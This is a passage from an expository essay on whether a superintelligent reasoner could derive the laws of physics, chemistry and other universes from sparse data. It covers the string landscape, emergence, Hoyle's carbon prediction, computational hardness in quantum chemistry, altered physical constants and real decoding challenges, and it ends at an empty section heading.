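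Nick's doubt also assumes that chemistry must be derived from a theory of everything. Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond in the hydrogen molecule in 1927, long before string theory. They needed the charge and mass of the electron, which others had measured. All vacua with those same values and the same nuclei have the same chemistry, so a reasoner interested in chemistry doesn't need to choose among them.

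### The cost of searching the landscape

In 2006 the physicists Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas studied how hard it would be for a reasoner to find the exact vacuum, using a simplified model in which each flux adds a positive amount to a large negative number. The task is to choose the fluxes so that the total, the cosmological constant, is positive but only about 10⁻¹²⁰ in natural units. This resembles picking numbers from a long list so that they add up to a given sum. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but Denef and Douglas showed that finding one is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

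Testing vacua one at a time is infeasible. If one in 10¹²⁰ has a small enough cosmological constant, a computer that tested 10⁴⁰ every second would need about 10⁸⁰ seconds to find one, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

Denef and Douglas's result is not a firm barrier, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the cases that physics presents may be easier. In 2017 Ning Bao, Raphael Bousso and colleagues studied a related model with a billion fields, each of which can settle in one of two states. Using a cleverer method than trial and error, they found a combination of states whose cosmological constant was about 10⁻¹²⁰. A superintelligence would presumably do better still.

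The toy models leave out a part of the problem that may be harder. They give each flux or field a known contribution to the cosmological constant, but in a real string vacuum the quantum fluctuations of every particle also contribute, and no one can calculate their sum to anything like 120 digits. The reasoner would also have to match the particles and their masses.

### What would settle it

Experiments can test the premises about gravity one by one. If the carrier of gravity had a small mass, some materials fell faster than others, or a new field existed alongside the metric, the spin-2 argument or Lovelock's theorem would not apply to our world. The premises have held in every test so far.

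A convincing proof that string theory is the only possibility would have to start from premises that physicists have tested or that consistency requires, and it would have to hold beyond the leading approximation. It could not assume maximal supersymmetry, which our world lacks, or conditions chosen because strings satisfy them. A single consistent amplitude for gravity that met the same premises but was not a string amplitude would refute the claim. Wan and colleagues have built counterexamples of this kind in simpler settings. Experiment could decide whether strings describe our world by detecting the heavy, high-spin particles that string theory predicts, but these may appear only near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the largest collider. Cheung and colleagues expect no help from experiment in the foreseeable future, "or perhaps ever".

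A single successful calculation would make Einstein's hope for laws without arbitrary constants much more credible. Experimenters have measured the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's as about 206.768. If someone calculated that ratio from a theory with no adjustable parameters, few physicists would attribute the agreement to chance.

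## Whether the laws of physics yield chemistry

A reasoner can do chemistry without a theory of everything, but it still has to work out the properties of actual substances from quantum mechanics. In 1929, two years after Heitler and London explained the hydrogen molecule, the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind much of physics and "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complex to solve. In the same passage, quoted in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021), he called for practical approximations that would explain complex atoms "without too much computation".

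In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Laughlin and Pines wrote Dirac's laws as a single equation. It adds up the kinetic energy of every electron and nucleus and the energy of the electric forces between every pair of them. Its only inputs are Planck's constant, the charge and mass of the electron, and the charges and masses of the nuclei. They accept that this equation governs air, water, rocks, fire and people. But they call the achievement a "pyrrhic victory" because, in their view, physicists have learned nothing from it about many of the things that matter most.

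The American physicist Philip Anderson had already given the general form of this objection in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, but denied that anyone could therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles have properties that single particles lack, and he thought discovering these properties took as much creativity as discovering the laws.

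Dirac and his critics agree about what governs matter. They disagree about what a person, or a superintelligence, could work out from it.

### What a few constants determine

Dirac was right about the simplest atom. Hydrogen has one proton and one electron, and a reasoner can estimate its size and energy in a few lines. Confining an electron to a region of size r gives it a momentum of about ħ/r, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Its energy of motion therefore rises as the region shrinks, while the attraction of the proton pulls it inward. The total energy is:

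E(r) = ħ² / (2mr²) − αħc / r

Here m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, and α is the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of the electric force. The total is lowest when r is ħ/(αmc), or about 0.053 nanometres. Pulling the electron out of the atom from there takes:

½ × α² × mc² = ½ × (1/137.04)² × 511,000 eV ≈ 13.6 eV

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. The estimate treats the electron crudely, but solving the Schrödinger equation gives the same answer. The measured value, 13.598 eV, is slightly below the calculated 13.606 eV because the proton also moves a little.

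The measured values of α and the electron's mass set the scale for the rest of chemistry. Breaking a chemical bond typically takes a few eV. The physicist Victor Weisskopf carried this kind of estimate much further in lectures from 1969. *Don't miss this one* (2015) reproduces the pages in which he calculates that a mountain must be less than 30 km high, or the rock at its base could not support it. Lifting one molecule's worth of silica, the main ingredient of rock, by 30 km takes about 0.18 eV, just over 1% of the 13.6 eV needed to ionize hydrogen. Earth's highest mountain is just under 9 km, so the limit is at least of the right order of magnitude.

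Explaining larger atoms also requires the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from occupying the same state. Without it, all the electrons in an atom would drop into the lowest state, and the elements would not fall into families with similar chemistry. Hydrogen's nth energy level contains n² orbitals, each with room for two electrons of opposite spin, so the first four levels hold 2, 8, 18 and 32 electrons. These numbers match the lengths of the first two rows of the periodic table, but not those of the later rows.

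| Row of the periodic table | Elements, if electrons did not repel each other | Actual number of elements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 18 |

If electrons did not repel one another, the third unreactive gas would be element 28 (nickel) rather than element 18 (argon). The inner electrons partly shield the outer ones from the nucleus's charge, which raises the energy of states in which an electron rarely comes close to the nucleus. Some states of the third level therefore fill only after the fourth has begun to fill. Physicists can calculate this effect for each atom, so the periodic table's real shape does follow from the laws, but deriving it takes a lot of approximate computation.

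Wolfgang Pauli inferred the exclusion principle in 1925 from measured spectra and the periodic table. In 1940 he proved that particles with the electron's spin must obey it in any quantum theory that is consistent with special relativity. A reasoner who knew quantum theory and special relativity could therefore have deduced the principle without observing any chemicals.

### The nuclei, and Hoyle's inference from carbon

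The equation for everyday matter does not determine which nuclei are stable. It applies equally well to atoms with 42 and 43 protons, but element 43, technetium, has no stable nucleus, so the Earth contains almost none of it. Chemists take the list of stable nuclei from experiment. To derive it, a reasoner would have to calculate the forces inside the nucleus very precisely.

Beryllium-8, with four protons and four neutrons, shows how precise the calculations must be. It splits into two helium nuclei because its energy is about 0.09 million electronvolts (MeV) too high for it to hold together. Its total binding energy is about 56.5 MeV, so a calculation that is off by only 0.2% could wrongly predict that it is stable. If beryllium-8 were stable, stars would make carbon by a much easier route, and the mix of elements might be very different.

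In 1953 the British astronomer Fred Hoyle learned something about the nucleus by reasoning backwards from the amount of carbon in the universe, without calculating these forces. Kragh's *When is a prediction anthropic?* reconstructs the argument. Stars make carbon when two helium nuclei form beryllium-8 and a third strikes it before it falls apart, about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds later. Edwin Salpeter had calculated that a hot enough star contains about one beryllium-8 nucleus for every ten billion helium nuclei. Hoyle found that this process was too slow for carbon to build up, because the carbon would turn into oxygen as stars produced it.

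Nuclei can hold only certain amounts of extra energy, and they fuse far more readily when their combined energy matches one of these levels in the nucleus they form. Hoyle concluded that carbon must have a level at 7.68 MeV, which would speed up its production about ten million times. He also checked that oxygen's nearest level, at 7.10 MeV, lay just below the combined energy of carbon and helium, 7.16 MeV, so the carbon would survive.

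Ward Whaling and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested the prediction by firing heavy hydrogen nuclei at nitrogen. The reaction produces carbon and a helium nucleus, and the helium comes out with less energy when the carbon is left in an excited state. They found such a state at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV.

Hoyle's prediction had more precedent than many accounts suggest. Two physicists had reported a carbon energy level at 7.62 MeV in 1940, though a later, more precise experiment failed to find it. Kragh finds no evidence for the popular story that Hoyle argued from the existence of life. *The 12C Hoyle State and the Multiverse* (Chadwick, 2015) uses a simple statistical model to estimate that a carbon level had about a 7% chance of falling in the range that stars need. On that estimate, finding one there gave just under four bits of evidence that Hoyle's reasoning was sound rather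 than lucky.

Even so, Hoyle's prediction of an energy level in carbon-12 is one of the best cases for the view that an ordinary fact can reveal deep physics. In 2011 Evgeny Epelbaum and colleagues calculated the same level from the forces between protons and neutrons, which they had fitted to measurements, with an uncertainty of about 3 MeV. Hoyle's inference was far more precise, but he started from the measured ratio of helium, carbon and oxygen in the stars and combined it with laboratory data on three nuclei and models of red giant stars. A video of an apple would provide none of this information, even though it records light from carbon compounds.

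### What theorists would not think to look for

*From simple liquids to colloids and soft matter* (Evans, Frenkel and Dijkstra, 2019) quotes Weisskopf's 1977 thought experiment about what intelligent theoretical physicists could predict from theory alone if they had lived inside closed buildings since birth. He expected them to predict atoms, molecules, crystals and gases, "but most likely not the existence of liquids". Particles form a gas when they move too fast to stick together, and a crystal is the most orderly way to pack them. No equally simple reasoning leads to a liquid, which is dense like a crystal but disordered like a gas.

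Whether particles can form a liquid depends on details of the forces between them. Hard balls that do not attract each other form only a gas-like fluid and a crystal. Attraction can produce a liquid, but only if its range is long enough. Evans and colleagues describe theoretical studies from the 1990s of small particles suspended in a solvent, where adding a polymer makes the particles attract each other over a range that depends on the polymer's size. The theorists predicted that the liquid would be unstable if the range was too short, and experiments soon confirmed this.

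A theorist in Weisskopf's building who had a computer could therefore discover liquids by accident while simulating particles that attract each other. Francesco Paesani's group has come close to doing this for water, although they already knew it was a liquid. They fitted a model to quantum calculations on small clusters of molecules, and simulations with it reproduce many properties of liquid water and ice. Weisskopf's doubt still applies to theorists who work only with pencil and paper, and to those whose simulations never use the right temperature and pressure.

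Anderson's favourite example was ammonia. Chemists draw it as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. The molecule's lowest-energy state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, so the nitrogen has no preferred side. Anderson challenged his readers to predict this flipping from the fundamental laws without first imagining the pyramid, even though no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape.

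Other molecules raise the same difficulty. *Where does a molecule begin?* (2026) recalls the chemist R. Guy Woolley's point that exact solutions of the full equation look the same from every direction and treat identical nuclei alike, so chemists can't get a molecule's structure directly from them. Instead, they hold the nuclei still at chosen positions and solve for the electrons, a step Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?* (2025) stresses that Born and Oppenheimer assumed these fixed positions.

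Treating the nuclei as fixed while solving for the electrons is a good approximation, and a reasoner could justify it without laboratory chemistry. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so electrons adjust almost at once when nuclei move. The reasoner could then try many arrangements of nuclei and look for those with the lowest energy. For ammonia, it would find both pyramid-shaped arrangements and the low energy barrier between them.

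A sugar molecule and its mirror image have practically the same energy, and a molecule with some forty atoms never turns into its mirror image on its own. Anderson notes that living things make only one of the two forms. The laws of physics do not determine which one, so a reasoner would need at least one observation of life on Earth to know which form is in an apple.

Anderson's other main example is superconductivity, in which some cold metals lose all electrical resistance. Physicists already knew of the effect when they found the last of the laws needed to explain it, but the explanation took them about another thirty years. This is strong evidence that the derivation is hard for people, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which could do thirty years of thinking in about a sixtieth of a second if it thought as fast as the humans in *That Alien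 Message*.

Laughlin and Pines make the stronger claim that some behaviour cannot be calculated from the microscopic equation. They point out that certain measurements on superconductors and semiconductors give combinations of the fundamental constants exactly, however impure the sample, while all calculations on large samples are approximate. They argue that someone locked in a room with the equation could not find the rules behind such behaviour without experiments.

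History supports them only in part. In 1980, experimenters found that the resistance of a thin semiconductor layer changes in exact steps in the quantum Hall effect, before theorists understood why the steps were exact. But Brian Josephson predicted the superconducting effects in 1962, when he worked out how a current would pass between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier, and experimenters confirmed his prediction the following year. He started from a theory that others had devised to explain a known effect, so he was not working from the equation alone.

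The claim that no derivation exists is also too strong. In 2015 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis proved that the steps in the quantum Hall effect are very nearly exact in a large class of microscopic models. They assumed an energy gap between the lowest state and the next, which is hard to derive for a real material.

The same robustness makes it harder to work backwards from ordinary objects to the laws. All crystals carry sound, whatever their atoms are like, so listening to a crystal reveals little about its atoms, as Laughlin and Pines observe. An apple's firmness also reveals little about its atoms, since even hard balls and springs could produce it.

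### The cost of calculation

A reasoner that knows exactly what to calculate may still be unable to calculate it. Suppose it describes an electron's position using ten points in each of three directions, which takes 1,000 numbers. Quantum mechanics assigns a number to every combination of positions, so k electrons take 1,000ᵏ numbers. A water molecule has ten electrons and takes 10³⁰ numbers. Caffeine has 102 electrons and takes 10³⁰⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Laughlin and Pines concluded that no computer will ever solve the Schrödinger equation accurately for more than about ten particles. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that faster hardware cannot keep up with the exponential growth in the calculation.

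This arithmetic applies to storing the complete solution, but chemists usually want only an energy, and several shortcuts give energies for molecules with far more than ten electrons. The standard method for accurate work, CCSD(T), first treats each electron as responding to the average of the others, then corrects for the way electrons avoid one another in pairs and threes. The computation grows as the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling* (Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2026) says that this approach routinely handles weakly correlated molecules, for which the averaged picture is nearly right and which make up most of chemistry. However, the method does not guarantee a limit on the error.

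At room temperature, an error of 0.06 eV in a reaction's calculated energy barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold. Pulling a water molecule apart into bare nuclei and electrons takes about 2,080 eV, so 0.06 eV is only about one part in 35,000 of the molecule's total energy. Chemists rely on most of the error cancelling when they subtract one calculated energy from another.

Density functional theory takes much less computation. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, the average number of electrons at each point. On the grid above, the density takes 1,000 numbers for either water or caffeine. No one has a usable form of the universal functional, the exact formula that turns a density into an energy, so chemists use approximate functionals, many of which contain numbers fitted to experiments.

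In *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, Chan (2024) judges these functionals accurate enough for the electronic energy in most calculations of how a drug binds to a protein. They are less reliable for metals such as iron, whose electrons interact strongly. One example is nitrogenase, the bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers studying it compare several functionals and keep the conclusions that agree with one another and with experiments, which is what Laughlin and Pines meant when they called such methods "art keyed to experiment".

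### What the hardness theorems rest on

Computer scientists have tried to prove that no method can remove the difficulty. O'Gorman and colleagues showed that finding the lowest energy of a set of electrons is QMA-complete when the electrons are restricted to a fixed list of possible states. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, contains problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly if given the right quantum state as a proof. A fast method for every case of the electron problem would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in QMA. Computing the universal functional is also QMA-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in QMA.

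The hard cases in O'Gorman and colleagues' proof don't resemble molecules. They contain no nuclei, and their difficulty comes from a specially chosen list of states. O'Gorman and colleagues left open whether the problem stays hard with real nuclei and no restriction on the states. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it does, even if every nucleus has the charge of a single proton. But as Leimkuhler and colleagues describe the result, it allows arbitrary arrangements of nuclei. Real nuclei would not usually stay in an arrangement designed to encode a hard problem, because the forces between them would move them out of it.

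These theorems compare the difficulty of problems without proving that any of them takes a long time to solve. *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (2025) notes that P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly, is a conjecture. If it is true, no ordinary computer can quickly solve every case of a QMA-hard problem. Extending this conclusion to quantum computers requires another unproved assumption.

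In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, grows exponentially with n. The new methods are not known to run in polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast algorithm. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps, for example, would also violate the hypothesis, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. P versus NP remains open, and the refutation does not provide a quick way to calculate the properties of molecules. It does make it unwise to predict, as Laughlin and Pines did, what no computer will ever do.

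As with the search for a string vacuum, the cases that matter may be much easier than the worst ones. O'Gorman and colleagues proved that even the Hartree–Fock method, the averaged picture from which CCSD(T) starts, is NP-complete to optimise in general, yet chemists run it successfully every day. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) accepts that people can construct artificial problems that defeat ordinary computers but not quantum ones, and leaves open whether ordinary molecules and materials resemble those problems.

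Chan gives a physical reason to expect that most do not. Distant parts of a molecule hardly affect each other, which is why chemists can talk about the same kind of carbon atom in thousands of compounds. A calculation can therefore treat a large molecule as many small, overlapping problems. Chan presents this locality as an empirical principle, without claiming a proof.

The same limits apply to nature. *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026) suggests that in hard cases natural systems only get close to their lowest-energy state. Window glass, for example, would have less energy as a crystal, but its atoms do not reach that arrangement. To predict how glass behaves, a reasoner therefore has to follow how it cools, and never needs to solve the hardest version of the problem. With a large quantum computer, it could in principle follow the motion of the electrons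 and nuclei step by step, and the computation required would grow far more slowly than exponentially. It would still need to know how the atoms were arranged at the start.

### Predictions in practice

Crystals provide one of the fairest tests of what chemists can now predict. In the blind tests that the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre organises, chemists determine the structure of a crystal and keep it secret while other groups try to predict it from a diagram of the molecule. Different ways of packing the same molecules often differ in energy by less than 0.02 eV per molecule. The seventh test, with results published in 2024, had seven targets. Many groups found the known crystals of a small, flexible farm chemical, but few succeeded with the more complicated targets. Two groups correctly predicted that a crystal would be disordered, which no group had done in a blind test before.

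Approximations are also becoming less dependent on experiment. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a functional that a neural network learned from a large set of computationally intensive quantum calculations. Its typical error for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms was about 0.04 eV, which chemists regard as accurate. This weakens the complaint about "art keyed to experiment", since a reasoner in a locked room could compute such training data itself. But the calculations cover mainly small molecules, and a functional trained on them may fail for a material with strongly interacting electrons.

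Physicists can now predict some superconductors before anyone has made them, provided they have the right concept. In 2017 Hanyu Liu and colleagues calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct near room temperature under enormous pressure. By 2019 experimenters had made it and found superconductivity at about 250 kelvin (−23 °C). The calculation relied on the 1957 theory of superconductivity and on a customary value for the repulsion between electrons. No comparable calculation preceded the 1986 discovery of superconductivity in the cuprates, a family of copper compounds, and in 2024 Chan still listed designing better ones as an open problem.

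Even when chemists can calculate energies accurately, some problems require too many of them. Chan estimates that calculating how tightly a drug binds to a protein takes about 100 million energies, because the protein and the water around it keep moving. Finishing in a day would leave less than a millisecond for each, so researchers instead train faster models on a smaller number of quantum calculations.

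In *That Alien Message*, the humans need chemistry of this kind to escape. They spend about a century solving the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, then design molecules in simulation and have a laboratory make them. By then they have read the aliens' physics papers, so they do not derive the chemistry from the original frames. The nearest real achievement, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, also relied on other people's experiments, since it learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

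A stricter test would leave out the chemical data. Researchers could give an AI system the equation, the constants and a list of stable nuclei, and train it only on its own calculations. They would then ask it to predict the melting points, colours and crystal structures of substances it had never encountered, including some with strongly interacting electrons. To also test Weisskopf's and Anderson's doubts, they would have to ask a more open question, such as what forms a large quantity of water can take, without mentioning that one of them is a liquid.

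## Whether the laws of another universe could be deduced

A reasoner that can calculate chemistry from our physical laws can run the same calculation with other laws. The result would show what a universe with those laws would be like, but not whether one exists. To learn which laws hold in another universe, the reasoner needs evidence from it, such as a signal or the video Nick imagined.

### Chemistry with other constants

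Much of chemistry hardly depends on the physical constants. Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass all disappear from the equation for everyday matter if one treats the nuclei as infinitely heavy, measures lengths in hydrogen radii, and measures energies in multiples of the 13.6 eV needed to ionise hydrogen. Frank Wilczek's *QCD and Natural Philosophy* calls the result a "zero-parameter theory of structural chemistry". Doubling the electron's mass would halve the size of every molecule and double the strength of every bond, but the angle between the bonds in a water molecule would remain 104.5 degrees. Two string vacua with different electron masses could therefore have nearly the same molecules on different scales.

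Two pure numbers complicate this simple scaling: the fine-structure constant α, which determines how much relativity affects the electrons, and β, the electron's mass divided by the proton's, which is about 1/1,836. King, Siddiqi and colleagues (2010), in *Chemistry as a function of the fine-structure constant*, recalculated the properties of molecules with other values of both. Apart from the overall change of scale, making α seven times larger weakens the bond between oxygen and hydrogen in water by about 0.3 eV, or 6%, and reduces the molecule's dipole moment, the separation of charge that lets water dissolve salt, by at least 10%. Making β a hundred times larger strengthens the same bond by about 0.5 eV.

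A solid needs nuclei that stay near their positions as well as strong bonds. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark estimates that a nucleus in an ordered structure jitters by about β^¼ of the distance to its neighbours, where β is the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's. That fraction is 15% in our universe, but it would be 48% if β were a hundred times larger, and such a structure would probably not last. A reasoner that checked only the bond energies would miss this instability.

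Dergachev, Tran Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Extreme Variations of Fundamental Constants*, made larger changes. They reduced the speed of light in their calculations, which affects atoms in the same way as raising α. If light is k times slower, only elements with up to about 168/k protons are stable, so at a tenth of its speed the periodic table ends at sulfur, element 16. At about a fourteenth, neon stops being inert and its outer electrons resemble carbon's. Ammonia, Anderson's example of a pyramid, becomes flat at about a twentieth. Water changes shape twice:

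| Speed of light | Angle of the water molecule | Dipole moment (debyes) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 104.5° | 1.86 |
| About 1/14 | 90° | 2.14 |
| About 1/18 | 180° | 0 |

A straight water molecule has no dipole moment and would be a poor solvent for salts.

King and colleagues calculated that water's dipole moment falls when α is seven times larger, whereas Dergachev and colleagues calculated that it is 15% higher when α is fourteen times larger. Both could be right, since they used different values of α, but nobody can check by measuring water in another universe. Chemists can at least test their methods on heavy elements, because relativity affects mercury's innermost electrons in our universe about as much as it would affect oxygen's if α were ten times larger.

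The chemistry of light molecules changes little when the physical constants change, so a reasoner can predict it without knowing the constants precisely but can infer little about the constants from it. A video from another universe could show ordinary water even if the fine-structure constant, α, were several times larger there than in ours.

### A universe without the weak force

*A Universe Without Weak Interactions* (Harnik, Kribs and Perez, 2006) describes a hypothetical universe without the weak force, which turns protons into neutrons and neutrons into protons. The weak force causes one kind of radioactivity. A star like the Sun also needs it to start fusing ordinary hydrogen, because the first step is for two protons to form deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

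Harnik and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing the amount of ordinary matter in the early universe, relative to light, about a hundredfold, while keeping the other forces as they are. The Big Bang then produces the usual proportions of hydrogen and helium, but about a quarter of the hydrogen, by mass, is deuterium. Protons can fuse with deuterium without the weak force. In a simulation, a star with 2% of the Sun's mass burned steadily for roughly seven billion years.

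Clavelli and White replied in *Problems in a weakless universe* that life there would lack oxygen. Most of our oxygen comes from exploding massive stars, and those explosions need the weak force. They estimated that the kind of supernova that could still occur supplies less than 1% of our oxygen. They also argued that the thin gas there would take 10 to 100 billion years to cool enough to form stars, and that planets without radioactive heat would soon lose their volcanoes.

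Another of their objections seems weaker. They wrote that if the forces merge into one at high energy, α in this universe would be 8/3 of ours, which would significantly change chemical binding. Atoms would indeed be 2.7 times smaller and bonds about seven times stronger. But the results of King and colleagues suggest that light molecules would keep nearly the same shapes, so similar chemistry could occur at a higher temperature.

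In *Universes without the Weak Force* (2018), Grohs, Howe and Adams found a gap in the original calculation. The Big Bang would leave about as many free neutrons as free protons, and these would fuse in the gas clouds before stars formed. They calculated that the extra heat would delay star formation but not prevent it, and that the smallest stars would shine for 3 to 30 billion years. They thought later generations of stars could make oxygen by adding protons to carbon, though nobody has studied those reactions well. Nearly all the water would be heavy water. Most plants and animals on Earth die if it replaces about half the water in their bodies, so life there would have had to evolve with it from the start.

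These physicists knew which laws they were studying, yet no one examined an important effect for twelve years, and it is still uncertain how much oxygen their universe would have. Harnik and colleagues also kept that universe as close to ours as they could, because a less familiar one would have required "horrendously complicated calculations". A superintelligence would have its clearest advantage in this kind of work, which takes calculation and care but no observations.

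Fred Adams, one of the 2018 team, had studied more generally in 2008 which constants allow stars. He varied the strength of gravity, α and the rate of nuclear reactions over many powers of ten, and found that about a quarter of the combinations allowed stars to burn steadily. His review *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) explains why α has both an upper and a lower limit. For stars to work, α must be less than 1, but if it is too small, nuclei repel each other so weakly that a star burns all its fuel at once.

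### Inferring the world outside a simulation

The people in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* have the opposite task of inferring the laws from the results. Their first clue to the geometry is that a cell resembles its neighbour in the same row more than its neighbour in the next row. In an ordinary flat picture, the resemblance would depend only on distance. But the equations they find from the second grid "don't seem to be enough to make a universe", and thousands of years later the aliens' physics is still "not fully known".

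A reader objected in 2008 that these people succeed by modifying the physics they already know and projecting it onto a grid. That is a fair description of the story, and the method works only if the other universe is similar enough to ours. The aliens' space has five dimensions. If all five were large and otherwise like ours, electric forces would spread out faster and fall with the fourth power of distance. The energy of an electron confined to a region of size r would be:

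E(r) = ħ² / (2mr²) − k / r³

Here k measures the strength of the attraction. With the 1/r term of our universe, the energy has a minimum, which sets the size of the hydrogen atom. With a 1/r³ term, the energy has no minimum because the attraction always dominates at short distances, so the atom collapses. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest pointed out in 1917 that planetary orbits would also be unstable in such a space.

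So the humans could not assume that the aliens' world is made of atoms like ours. They could rule out the most obvious extension of our physics, because the frames show rocks and tentacles that hold together. But they would have to guess what replaces it, with no experience of any matter that works that way.

The aliens are also sending them pictures, an advantage that most inhabitants of a simulation would lack. A program that runs correctly gives the same results on every general-purpose computer with enough memory. If a simulation ran without errors or outside interference, no experiment inside it could reveal what kind of machine was running it, let alone the laws of the universe containing that machine.

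In 2012, Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed looking for signs that our universe is a simulation that divides space into a grid of points, as physicists' own simulations of the strong force do. On a grid with spacing b, no particle can have a momentum much greater than ħ/b, so the energies of the most powerful cosmic rays imply that any such grid has a spacing below about 10⁻²⁷ metres. A cubic grid also has preferred directions. If the spacing were close to that limit, the arrival directions of the highest-energy cosmic rays would reflect the grid's axes.

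Nobody has found such a pattern. Its absence is weak evidence against a simulation, because the proposal assumes that the simulators use an early version of our technique. Even a clear grid would show how the simulators wrote the program, but not the physics of their universe.

### Two attempts at decoding

In June 2022, someone who wanted to test the premise of Yudkowsky's story posted a 16,760-byte file on a web forum and asked readers to find the process that had generated it. Readers found it in two days, although they had been given two weeks.

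The file contained 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program that generated it works along the list and appends numbers to the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, both lie between −2 and 2, it appends ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves on two places. Otherwise it appends half of a and moves on one. The readers first realised that every eight bytes stood for one number. They then noticed that many numbers came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15, and that some were exactly half of an earlier one. The winner's program, about a dozen lines long, reproduced the file exactly.

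This is evidence for Yudkowsky's side. A standard compression program had shrunk the file only to 59% of its size, so people found a short law that a general method had missed. But the numbers were in the format that nearly all computers use, and the winner said knowing this had saved a lot of time. The file also recorded every step of the process without noise, whereas a video of an apple records only a small part of a much larger system.

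The organiser admitted that the puzzle was too easy and said that the output of a cryptographic random-number generator would have been nearly impossible to decode. Such a generator can be a short program, so a short law can still be extremely hard to find. A follow-up puzzle, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that did only whole-number arithmetic and took nearly ten minutes to run. At that speed, testing a million candidate programs would take 19 years. None of the replies contained a solution.

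A larger public experiment took longer, just over a year. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message designed by the artist Daniela de Paulis and her colleagues. According to the SETI Institute, thousands of people joined the online discussion and submitted hundreds of possible solutions. De Paulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a father and daughter decoded the message on 7 June 2024 and found an image of five amino acids. They could recognise amino acids because they shared the senders' chemistry. Even so, ESA said the message's meaning was still open to interpretation.

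### Universes that send nothing

Tegmark's paper proposes that everything that exists mathematically also exists physically, which would give us a way to reason about universes that never make contact. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract objects with relations between them, so the Game of Life would be one universe, and a world that obeyed Newton's laws exactly would be another.

If Tegmark is right, a reasoner could list other universes without observing anything. A finite description is a string of symbols, and a computer can print all such strings in order of length. The list would eventually include the laws of whichever universe Nick had in mind. It would leave out structures that have no finite description, such as one with a constant whose endless digits follow no pattern. Tegmark later suggested that only computable structures exist, which would avoid this problem.

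But like Hutter's string of all the binary numbers, the list is useless without the address of a particular universe, and an observer who receives no data from that universe gets none of the bits of its address from it.

The reasoner might still hope to work out what most universes are like, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and nobody has found a justified way to do so. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal shares never add up to one. Counting how many of the first million universes on a list have some feature doesn't help either, because the answer depends on the order of the list. For example, half the whole numbers are even when listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are when two odd numbers come before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), although both lists contain every number.

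The same problem affects single constants. Suppose α could lie anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. If equal intervals are equally likely, the chance that α is no larger than in our universe is 0.7%. If equal powers of ten are equally likely, it is 79%. Adams's figure of a quarter depends on a similar choice. Grohs and colleagues call the distribution of constants "as-yet-unknown", and Harnik and colleagues leave the probability of their universe to be determined by a deeper theory such as the string landscape.

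Solomonoff's prior gives weights that sum to at most one. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and the prior was devised for prediction, so showing that universes exist in those proportions would take a further argument.

Burov and Tsvelik (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology*, show how much can depend on the weighting. They count 28 kinds of bond among hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and estimate that life requires these bonds to meet about a hundred conditions. Only the temperature relative to the strength of the bonds can be adjusted. If each condition were a random inequality, the chance of meeting all hundred by adjusting that one quantity would be 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰. They conclude that our laws have a very special form.

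That number describes random inequalities, and no one has shown that possible laws of physics behave like them. Burov and Tsvelik also report the objection that evolution may have fitted life to the available bonds. If so, many of the hundred demands were never conditions the laws had to meet. Harnik and colleagues suspect that a wide range of habitable universes look nothing like ours. If they are right, knowing that a universe contains life would do little to narrow down its laws.

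### Tests in worlds with invented laws

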